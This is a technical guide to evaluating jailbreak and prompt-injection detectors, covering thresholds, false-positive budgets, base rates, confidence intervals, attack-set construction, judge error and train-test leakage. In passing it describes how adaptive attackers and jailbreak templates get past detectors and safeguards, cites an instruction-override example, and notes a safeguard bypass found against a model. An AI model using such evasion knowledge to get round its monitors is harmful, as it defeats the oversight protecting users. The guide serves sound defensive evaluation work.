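# Reporting the recall of safety detectors on adversarial test sets: confidence intervals, thresholds and held-out data

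## Understand what a detector test measures

A safety detector is a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs, and sometimes its outputs, and flags those that look like attacks. Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a product review. Developers and buyers usually judge a detector by running it on a collection of known attacks and reporting the share it catches, at a setting that keeps false alarms rare. That share depends on the detector, the setting, how the collection was put together, and which prompts happened to end up in it.

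### Scores and thresholds

Prompt-injection detectors are mostly small text classifiers that check what tools return to an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or a mailbox). Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of them, ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Content filters are often language models fine-tuned to recognise a forbidden subject. The filter described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which was built at Anthropic, reads each answer together with the question, since some harmful answers look innocent alone. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The model computes those numbers anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. Kramár,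 Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their results informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini against requests for help with cyberattacks.

Most of these detectors output a score. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* shows a score of 0.001 for a harmless text and 1.000 for one that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Many real inputs score in between, and the detector flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs.

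Setting the threshold means deciding which mistakes to accept, and operators choose differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably benign in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin, though Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

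### One table, and the metrics that come from it

Suppose a company wants to screen the prompts people send to its assistant. It has a finished detector and will accept false alarms on at most 1% of harmless prompts, which is its false-alarm budget. It runs the detector on 500 harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that no more than 5 of them score above it. Then it tests the detector on a fresh set of 1,000 harmless prompts and 200 attacks. The attacks come from 10 families of 20, where a family is a group of prompts made by the same method or from the same template.

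| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign prompts | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 180 / 200 = 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, here 8 / 1,000 = 0.8%. The company measured this realized FPR on fresh prompts after fixing the threshold, so it can differ from the company's 1% target. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks, here 180 / 188 = 95.7%.

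Recall uses only the top row of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the bottom row. If the company had tested twice as many harmless prompts, neither rate would have changed except by chance. Precision uses both rows, so it would have dropped to about 92%.

An operating point is a threshold together with the recall and false-positive rate (FPR) it gives. The company's is 90% recall at 0.8% FPR. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest gives a series of operating points, and plotting recall against FPR for all of them gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counted as half. The company's test set contains 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 such pairs, so with no ties, an AUROC of 0.98 would mean that the attack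 scored higher in 196,000 of them.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what any of them will catch in use. If 50 of the 1,000 harmless prompts score above every attack and the other 950 score below every attack, the AUROC is a high 0.95. But recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero, because the threshold has to be above at least 40 of those 50 prompts and therefore above every attack.

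A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks when false alarms must be rare. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals against twelve jailbreak families. On Llama-3, with false alarms limited to 1%, the detector with the best average AUROC (0.962) caught 17% of attacks, averaged over families. A plain linear probe with a lower AUROC (0.938) caught 42%, so choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the worse detector for that limit. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports an agent monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 that detected none of 38 positive cases at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases beforehand and therefore labels the result insufficiently supported, but a monitor that catches a useful share of cases would be unlikely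 to miss all 38.

### Why a 1% false-positive rate is high

Attacks are rare in most traffic, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate (FPR) can flag more harmless inputs than attacks. If a detector has 90% recall and a 1% FPR, and 1,000 of its 100,000 inputs are attacks, it flags 900 attacks and 990 harmless inputs. About 48% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of the inputs are attacks, it flags 90 attacks and 999 harmless inputs, and about 8% of its flags are correct.

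In general, with π for the share of inputs that are attacks, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is small, lowering F can improve precision far more than raising R can. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead increases precision to 47%.

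The company's 95.7% precision is therefore an artefact of its test set, in which one prompt in six is an attack. Published evaluations have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets. None of the eleven varied that share. One of their own detectors had a precision of only 7.6% when they recomputed it at a 2% attack rate, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that the precision of a fine-tuned injection detector falls from 89% when one input in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is, with no change to the detector. Since operators seldom know the attack rate in their own traffic, precision is only worth quoting with an assumed attack rate.

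The burden of a false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) consider a security team that gets 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A 1% false-positive rate sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts, and a 1.5% rate sends about 750, so a difference that would be easy to overlook in a test report adds about 250 emails a day. If flags go to a second automatic check instead, false alarms use computing time. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) simulated attacks in 1% of tool outputs and found that a standard probe at the default threshold of 0.5 sent a median of 315,000 outputs per million to the second check. At one second each, those checks would take 88 hours.

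False alarms compound further for agents, because one task involves several tool outputs and a single false alarm can stop the task. Liu found that the detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged output was a message confirming a password change.

Developers who run detectors on live traffic therefore keep the false-positive rate well below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that their research versions refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and their production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month. The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as false ones, so the false-positive rate on that traffic cannot have been much higher.

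### What each set of data is for

Building and testing a detector takes four sets of data. Developers fit the detector's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose between versions and settings, such as the architecture, the number of training steps and the layer of the model to probe. Once the detector is finished, they use the calibration set, which is usually all benign, only to set the threshold. After everything else is fixed, they measure recall and the realized FPR once on the test set, which contains both attacks and benign inputs. Bista and colleagues give the order as train, validate, freeze the detector, calibrate on separate legitimate data, deploy. Their phishing study used 26,202 emails for training, 3,742 for validation, 2,000 (all legitimate) for calibration and 7,991 for testing.

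The invented company's calibration set is its 500 harmless prompts, and its test set is its 200 attacks and 1,000 other harmless prompts. The company chose the threshold so that at most 5 of the 500 would score above it, so that result gives little information about how many of the next 500 will. It needs the other 1,000 harmless prompts to estimate that.

Kramár and colleagues use three sets rather than four, with no prompt in common, and choose the threshold on the validation set by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. This is defensible as long as nobody uses the test data to choose the threshold. Problems arise when a team looks at test results, adjusts something and tests again, because it will tend to keep whichever version happened to do well on those particular prompts.

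### Why the count varies, and what a 95% interval means

Suppose the company's detector has a true recall of exactly 90%: over an endless supply of attacks from the same source, it would catch nine in ten. A test on 200 of them will not reliably give 180 catches. If each attack is an independent draw with the same chance of being caught, the number of catches follows the binomial distribution, the one that also governs the number of heads in a run of coin tosses. For n attacks and true recall p, the probability of exactly k catches is

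P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attacks the detector catches. The average count is np, here 180, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)), here about 4.2. Exactly 180 catches would turn up in only about 9% of such tests. About 95% of them would give between 172 and 188, so an unchanged detector could report a recall anywhere from 86% to 94%.

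False alarms vary in the same way, and the variation is large relative to the count because there are so few of them. With a true false-positive rate of 1%, 1,000 harmless prompts produce 10 false alarms on average, but 8 or fewer about one time in three. Even a true rate of 1.5%, well over the company's budget, would produce 8 or fewer about 4% of the time. The company's 0.8% is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that the detector is within budget.

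A confidence interval gives the range of true recall rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For 180 catches out of 200, a standard method gives a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The "95%" describes the method. If a hundred teams each drew their own 200 attacks from the same source and computed an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true recall, and no team could tell from its own data whether its interval did. The interval applies only to the source that the sample came from. Next month's attacks may come from somewhere else, so the interval doesn't imply a 95% chance that next month's recall will fall between 85% and 93%.

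Many published error bars instead give the spread between several training runs of the same detector. Shire and Kim report both kinds for a detector that flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless but security-related prompts. The 95% interval for sampling ran from 28.8% to 34.2%, while the standard deviation between five training runs was 5.3 percentage points. Retraining changed the figure more than the choice of prompts did, and a reader who saw only one of the two numbers would have misjudged how uncertain the 31.4% was.

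### How adversarial test sets depart from random samples

The binomial calculation assumes independent draws from a fixed population. An adversarial test set is a collection of attacks that people wrote, generated or selected to get past a model or detector, and it violates that assumption in three ways.

The prompts come in related groups. Liu's main test on the AgentDojo benchmark has 432 injected tool outputs, all built from three attack templates. In the data that Tehabsim and colleagues used, one family has 500 prompts that share the same underlying request and differ mainly in a suffix. Their main detector, at a 5% budget, caught 0.2%, 3%, 11% and 100% of that family on four different models. With results that vary this much, the 500 prompts look more like a handful of observations than 500 separate ones. The invented company's 180 catches could likewise mean that its detector caught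 every prompt in nine families and none in a tenth.

Recall also depends on which prompts people chose for the test. There is no complete list of possible attacks to sample at random, so people collect prompts that are public, that their tools generate, or that once worked against some model. A detector with 90% recall on one mixture of prompts could have 60% on another.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Liu uses fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and so treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds on what a detector would achieve against someone trying to evade it. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure measures recall on one technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier.

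## Assemble and label the attack set

The company's detector flagged 180 of 200 attacks. To claim that it "catches 90% of jailbreaks", the evaluator has to treat those 200 as a sample from a larger population of attacks and describe that population. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) says that such a description needs a precise criterion for a successful attack, a distribution over the harmful goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, such as what they know about the system. The paper says this about attack success rates, the share of attacks that get a model to misbehave, but a detector test needs the same description.

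The company's description might read "single English prompts, made with ten published jailbreak methods by people who cannot see the detector's scores, with each method counting equally." The last clause is easy to leave out, but it matters because the company chose 20 prompts per method for convenience and has no evidence that attackers use the methods equally often. If the detector catches every attack from nine methods and none from the tenth, its recall on the test set is 90%, but if half of real attacks use the tenth method, its recall in use is 50%.

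The description should also separate plain harmful requests from requests wrapped in a jailbreak technique, as *SoK* (2025) does by tagging every jailbreak prompt in a large pool of public data. If a detector catches 95% of wrapped requests and 50% of plain ones, its recall is 90.5% on a set where 10% of requests are plain, and 72.5% on a set where 50% are.

### What each source of attacks represents

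Public benchmarks represent the attacks known when they were compiled. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises the standard collections because many repeat a few old templates that a detector can catch by keyword, while others come from competitions in which players tried to make a model print a set phrase rather than steal data. Testing on public prompts can therefore overstate a detector's performance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly but only 33.8% of new prompts that came from no public dataset. Overlap between public prompts and training data may explain part of that gap.

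Templates give the evaluator control, but the result depends on who fills them in. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks for the safety research organisation FAR.AI from 67 building blocks, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500 from the same blocks. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in some area of misuse. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) were universal.

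Automated generation uses a program to write or rewrite prompts, often keeping those that work best on a particular target. The resulting prompts represent attackers who have that tool and that target. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tuned their attacks on three models and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They bar any model used to build or tune attacks from also being a test subject, since the attacks would be unusually strong against it. Qwen2.5-7B nevertheless served in both roles, and they warn that the benchmark may overstate how much attacks weaken it. The same rule makes sense for detectors. If one detector's scores guided the generation, its recall on the resulting prompts isn't comparable with that of other detectors.

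Attacks written by red-teamers represent what motivated people try under particular rules. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) released 461,640 submissions from a public contest to hijack an email assistant. The number overstates their variety, because participants often sent the same prompt to several levels of the contest. Some submissions contained no attack and only tested how the defences reacted.

Logged traffic comes closest to what the company's detector will face, but someone has to find the attacks in it. If the team searches only the prompts the detector flagged, it will find only attacks the detector caught, so measured recall will always be 100%. A better plan is to read all the flagged prompts and a random 1% of the rest, and to count each attack found in that sample as 100 attacks. The estimate is unbiased in the long run but very unstable. If the team finds 45 attacks among the flagged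 prompts and none in the sample, estimated recall is 100%, but a single attack in the sample would lower it to 45 / 145, or 31%.

It is hard to say how much public benchmarks differ from real attack traffic. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two popular collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public corpus of real attacks to compare with.

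### Attacks selected because something missed them

Teams often build hard test sets by keeping the attacks that beat an existing system. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 90% of 1,000 attacks and miss independently of each other.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| A misses | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose detectors A and B each catch 900 of 1,000 attacks, and B catches 90 of the 100 that A misses. If the test set keeps only A's misses, A's recall on it is 0% and B's is 90%, although they are equally good on the full set. If it keeps only B's misses, the scores are swapped. The same thing happens when a developer collects attacks that bypass the current version of a detector and tests the next version on them. The new version will look much better even if its recall on fresh attacks hasn't changed.

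Keeping every attack that at least one of A and B missed treats them alike, but it gives both a recall of 90 / 190, or 47%. A third detector with 90% recall and independent misses would still score 90% on that set, so it would look nearly twice as good.

Real detectors tend to share blind spots. If B missed half of the attacks that A missed, it would score 50% on those attacks while keeping its 90% overall. The filtered set therefore measures how much B would add if the company ran it behind A. The pair would catch 990 of the 1,000 attacks if their misses were independent, and 950 with the shared blind spot. A's misses are the right test set for deciding whether to add B, as long as nobody reports B's score on them as its recall.

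Filtering by success against a model is easier to defend. An attack that the model would refuse anyway does little harm if the detector misses it, so a company guarding one model may reasonably want recall over the attacks that work on that model. It should name the model and version, because different attacks may work on another model or version. Detectors that played no part in the filtering can be compared on this set, but results for a probe that reads the same model's activations need careful interpretation. The model failed to treat these prompts as harmful, and the probe may miss them for the same reason.

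Maple and colleagues used a more elaborate filter. They ran about 12,000 hazardous prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They then ranked these prompts by how many models answered safely and had reviewers choose 24 of the top 75 for each of 11 hazards. The eight models in the final test gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the chosen prompts in their plain form and 18.65% under attack. The rise is informative because the underlying requests are the same in both conditions, but the 11.08% describes only requests that most models answer safely and a few don't.

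### Harmless prompts labelled as attacks

Some prompts in an attack set aren't attacks. *JavelinGuard* (2025) reprints a prompt that the WildGuardTest benchmark labels a jailbreak. In it, a user asks for help with a class assignment on translating a historical novel and happens to tell the model to override previous requests. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study and checked them against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

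Suppose a share e of the "attacks" is harmless and the detector flags those at rate F. If R is its recall on the real attacks, then

observed recall = (1 − e)R + eF, so R = (observed recall − eF) / (1 − e)

The company's detector flagged 180 of 200 labeled attacks, an observed recall of 90%. If e is 10%, 20 of the 200 are harmless. If F is 20%, the detector flagged 4 of those 20 and 176 of the 180 real attacks, so true recall is 97.8%. If F is 100%, it flagged all 20 and 160 of the 180 real attacks, so true recall is 88.9%. Label error therefore makes the reported recall too low when F is below R and too high when F is above R.

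The company's false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 0.8%, is a poor estimate of F. Harmless prompts end up in attack sets because they look like attacks, and a detector may flag them for the same reason. The company has to estimate e and F by having people relabel a random sample of the attack set, including both flagged and missed prompts, without seeing the detector's output. Checking only the misses would inflate measured recall, because the team would remove harmless prompts counted as misses but keep those counted as catches.

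Some labeling disagreements are about what counts as an attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested injection detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents. He left out categories such as instructions to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. But an attacker who plants such an instruction in someone else's email has hijacked the assistant. Both definitions are defensible, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing which categories the detector misses.

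### Automated judges and their errors

To build a set of attacks that work, a team has to decide which attempts succeeded. With thousands of responses to read, most teams leave this to a judge, usually a language model, which decides whether each response gave the attacker what they wanted.

Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly labelled 8 of 354 failures as successes (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 real successes (23.6%). These rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before a second review. The reviewers worked blind but rechecked only the cases where the judge and human had disagreed, which can lower the measured error but never raise it. The judge also missed a third of the successes in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, so a test set built from its verdicts would under-represent biology.

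As with a detector's false alarms, the effect of a 2.3% error rate depends on how common working attacks are. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts, of which 200 work, and keeps those this judge calls successful. It keeps 153 of the 200 and 18 of the other 800, so about 11% of the prompts it keeps are failures. If only 20 of the 1,000 work, it keeps 15 of them and 22 failures. The failed prompts may still be sincere attempts, but they are label errors if the team claims recall over working attacks, and the formula above then applies.

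Judges vary a good deal in accuracy. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, labelled 5.8% of failures as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. The first set came from the team that built JADES, which may have helped JADES there, but JADES also led on the second. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. But only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would have agreed 77.9% of the time. Of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge labelled as successes, 35% were failures.

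Part of the variation arises because judges define success differently. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even when its instructions would not have worked. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) requires the content to be correct and relevant, and by that standard rejects a substantial share of the labelled successes in four datasets. It treats these rejections as disagreements with the original labels, since nobody independently determined which judgements were right.

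If the judge's error rates are known, a standard correction recovers the true success rate from the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and specificity is the share of failures that it recognises. With the rates that Timm and colleagues measured, an observed 20% becomes 23.9%. For a weak judge the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

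The correction also assumes that the judge errs as often on the new responses as on the labelled ones. This assumption evidently fails for the MLCommons benchmark. On 859 human-labelled responses, the benchmark's judge passed 16.4% of the hazardous ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but this one flagged only 18.65% of responses to attacks in the benchmark itself, so the correction gives a negative attack success rate. The error rates differ perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when a labeller errs more on some kinds of item than others, error rates from a convenience sample misstate both the bias and the correction.

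*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four judges did only slightly better than chance on average against 6,642 human labels. But the humans labelled only responses that another judge had already called harmful. This removed most of the refusals that are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably do better on the full set of responses. These labels also can't be used to estimate how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

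### Whether the missed attacks would have worked

A detector that misses 10% of attacks might be missing the ones least likely to work. Biswas tested this with 210 documents containing injected instructions. Three detectors scored each document, at thresholds set for 1% false alarms on harmless prompts. Biswas then asked two small language models to summarise the same documents. About two in five injections worked. The table gives the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

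| Detector | Recall, all attacks | Missed attacks that worked | Caught attacks that worked | Recall, working attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 32% | 38% | 46% | 36% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 44% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 5% | 42% | 27% | 3% |

Missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones, and the intervals overlap for every detector, so the study doesn't support the idea that detectors mostly miss attacks that don't work. Restricting the set to working attacks would have changed recall by only a few points. However, only about 86 attacks worked, so the study could have overlooked a moderate difference, and neither model had any defence of its own.

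Biswas also measured how wrong the detectors were when they missed an attack. Severity is one minus the detector's score, averaged over the missed attacks, so a value near 1 means that the detector rated them almost certainly safe. In every test condition with enough misses to measure, severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The high severity is largely a result of the thresholds. The larger Prompt Guard had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed scored below 0.004 and had a severity above 0.996. The finding is a good reason not to read a low score as a low probability of attack, but it doesn't show whether the misses scored just under the threshold or far below it.

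### When two success rates can be compared

Developers often justify a detector by how much it lowers the attack success rate, and then compare that rate with someone else's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons are unsound. They consider a comparison sound if the two rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

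Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition failing is a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The study sampled 392 responses per request for the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but took only one response for the old method. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the gap could come largely from the extra tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from one model to each of 160 unmodified requests, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison on the same model had reached 88%.

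Detector figures have the same ambiguity. If a detector catches 90% of prompts and an attacker makes ten independent tries, it catches all ten only 35% of the time. The same detector could therefore be reported as catching 90% of prompts or as catching every try from 35% of such attackers, and readers may compare mismatched figures if a report leaves out the unit.

The second condition can fail even when the definitions match and the judge is the same. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, it correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend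 reporting judge errors separately for each system and attack method. Maple and colleagues went further and withheld their results for individual models on individual hazards. Any margin of error they could have reported would have covered sampling variation but not the judge's errors.

### Rare failures and adaptive attackers

When failures are rare, a test that finds none is weaker evidence than it looks. Kaur calculates this for a model's harmful outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to a detector's misses. If a detector misses 1 attack in 100, it has a 0.5% chance of catching all of 520 independent attacks. If it misses 1 in 1,000, the chance is 59%. To keep the chance of a test with no misses below 5%, the evaluator needs 299 attacks in the first case and 2,995 in the second.

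Kaur also asks how far a result should shift belief between a given failure rate and half that rate. With 520 attacks and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a result with no misses multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3, while a single miss multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.5. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 failures per 100,000, even 100,000 attacks without a miss cannot double the odds, so claims about failures that rare need some other kind of evidence.

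These figures assume independent trials, but a skilled red-teamer chooses each prompt in light of the last result. Kaur counts a hundred prompts chosen this way as one trial. How strongly a failed campaign is evidence of a good detector depends on how often such campaigns beat weak detectors compared with strong ones. If they beat 90% of weak detectors and 10% of strong ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the detector is strong by nine. If they beat 90% of weak detectors and 85% of strong ones, it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Few evaluators know either rate, because estimating the rate for weak detectors means running the same campaign against a detector already known to be weak.

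Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its recall below the figure measured on a fixed benchmark. No confidence interval computed from the benchmark covers that loss, because adaptive attacks come from a different population, chosen because the detector does badly on it. Even if the company used 10,000 independent benchmark attacks and estimated its 90% recall to within 0.6 points either way, recall against an adaptive attacker could still be 30%. Kaur makes the formal argument that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the evaluator can defend an assumption that links the two.

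Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out of their tests because of the cost, though they note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stall. They therefore describe their standard as a minimum level of resilience to fixed attacks. The company could describe its 90% figure the same way, then commission separate adaptive campaigns against the finished detector and report how many got through.

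## Split the data so that training, threshold choice and test share nothing

Suppose half of the company's 200 test attacks were also in the detector's training data, and the detector caught all 100 of them. Since it caught 180 attacks in total, it would have caught only 80 of the 100 new ones. The company would report 90% recall, but recall on new attacks would be 80%.

This is an example of leakage, where information about the test data reaches the detector's training or the choice of its settings. The table lists the main ways this happens, from the most obvious to the least.

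| What the two sides share | How to find it | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts | Compare hashes | Remove copies before splitting |
| Nearly identical prompts | N-gram overlap, MinHash, embeddings | Keep each cluster on one side |
| A template or an underlying request | Keep records of how each prompt was made | Split by family and by request |
| Chunks of one document | Keep document IDs | Split by document |
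| A source dataset | Train a classifier to name the source | Leave out whole datasets |
| Text the base model read in pretraining | Rarely possible | Test on attacks written after the model's training cutoff |
| Earlier test results | Log every test run | Use the test set once |

### Copies and near-copies

A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint that is always the same for identical texts. The team lowercases each prompt, removes extra spaces, hashes the result and looks for fingerprints that appear on both sides of the split. Changing one word in a prompt changes its fingerprint, so hashing finds only exact copies. These are common in public data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 datasets and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies across datasets. All the copies were harmless prompts, so they would mainly make false-positive rates look too low.

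N-gram overlap finds copied passages inside longer texts. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a common rule counts a test prompt as contaminated if it shares a 13-gram with the training data. The rule can't flag prompts shorter than 13 words, such as an eight-word request in AdvBench about getting and using firearms illegally.

MinHash finds copies with small edits. It breaks each prompt into overlapping pieces, such as every run of five characters. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two combined. If each has 100 pieces and they share 90, the similarity is 90 / 110, or 0.82. Comparing every pair directly is slow, since 12,000 prompts make 72 million pairs. MinHash instead applies a hash function to all the pieces of a prompt and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two prompts have the same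 smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches across 100 hash functions estimates it. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups the prompts by parts of these results and compares only those that agree on at least one part.

A similarity cut-off works better for long jailbreak templates than for short requests. Swapping a 40-character request inside a 1,000-character template leaves a similarity of about 0.92. Replacing one six-letter word in the middle of a 40-character request lowers the similarity to 0.57, so a cut-off of 0.8 would miss that pair.

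A sentence-embedding model can help find paraphrases because it turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives prompts with similar meanings similar vectors. The team looks up each test prompt's nearest neighbour in the training data and flags the pair if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, passes a cut-off such as 0.85. People still need to check the flagged pairs, because prompts on the same subject can have similar vectors without being paraphrases. *JailbreakBench* (2024), for instance, pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

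Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, used two of these checks to choose public datasets for a test of injection detectors. Narendra compared each dataset with all the others of its class, attack or benign, and admitted it only if at most 5% of its prompts shared a 13-gram with the others and at most 5% had a neighbour at a similarity of 0.85 or more. Among the fourteen admitted datasets, the highest rates were 0.07% for shared 13-grams and 0.87% for similar neighbours. AdvBench had little 13-gram overlap, as one would expect from short prompts, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase in the other datasets. For HarmBench, the paraphrase rate was about 10%, and Narendra rejected both.

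A 5% limit keeps the possible error in measured recall small. If 5% of the test attacks are copies that the detector always catches, and its recall on the rest is 80%, measured recall is 81%. But Narendra's audit compares the datasets only with one another. The detectors in the study read the internal states of existing safety models, and the audit can't show whether those models had already been trained on the same prompts.

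### Templates, requests and documents

Suppose the company wants to train a new version of its detector on half of its 200 attacks and test it on the other half. If it assigns attacks at random, about ten from each family go to each side. The chance that any of the ten families ends up entirely on one side is less than 1 in 100,000, so the training data will almost certainly include attacks made by the same method as every test attack. A family split instead assigns five whole families to training and the other five to testing.

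If the new version catches 98% of new prompts from families it has trained on and 60% of prompts from other families, the random split gives a recall of about 98% and the family split about 60%. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps predict how the detector will perform on a new jailbreak method. However, the family split leaves only five families for the test, and the result may depend heavily on which five.

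A family split isn't enough if the families share requests. Suppose the company made its attacks by wrapping the same 20 harmful requests in each of the ten methods. The family split then puts all 20 requests in both the training and test sets, and the detector could recognise test attacks by their subject. To prevent this, the company could train on ten of the requests in five of the methods, and test on the other ten requests in the other five methods. That gives it 50 attacks for training and 50 for testing. It has to leave out the remaining 100, because each combines a method from one set with a request from the other.

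Long documents cause the same problem when the team cuts them into chunks to fit a detector's length limit. If a document has ten chunks and each has a 20% chance of going to the test set, the document has an 89% chance of ending up on both sides of the split. The team can avoid this by giving each chunk the ID of its document and splitting by ID.

Teams with little data often use k-fold cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into k parts, or folds (usually five or ten), train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. Stratified k-fold gives every fold about the same share of attacks. Stratified group k-fold also keeps each group, such as a family, a document or a cluster of near-duplicates, within one fold. With five folds, each would contain two of the company's families.

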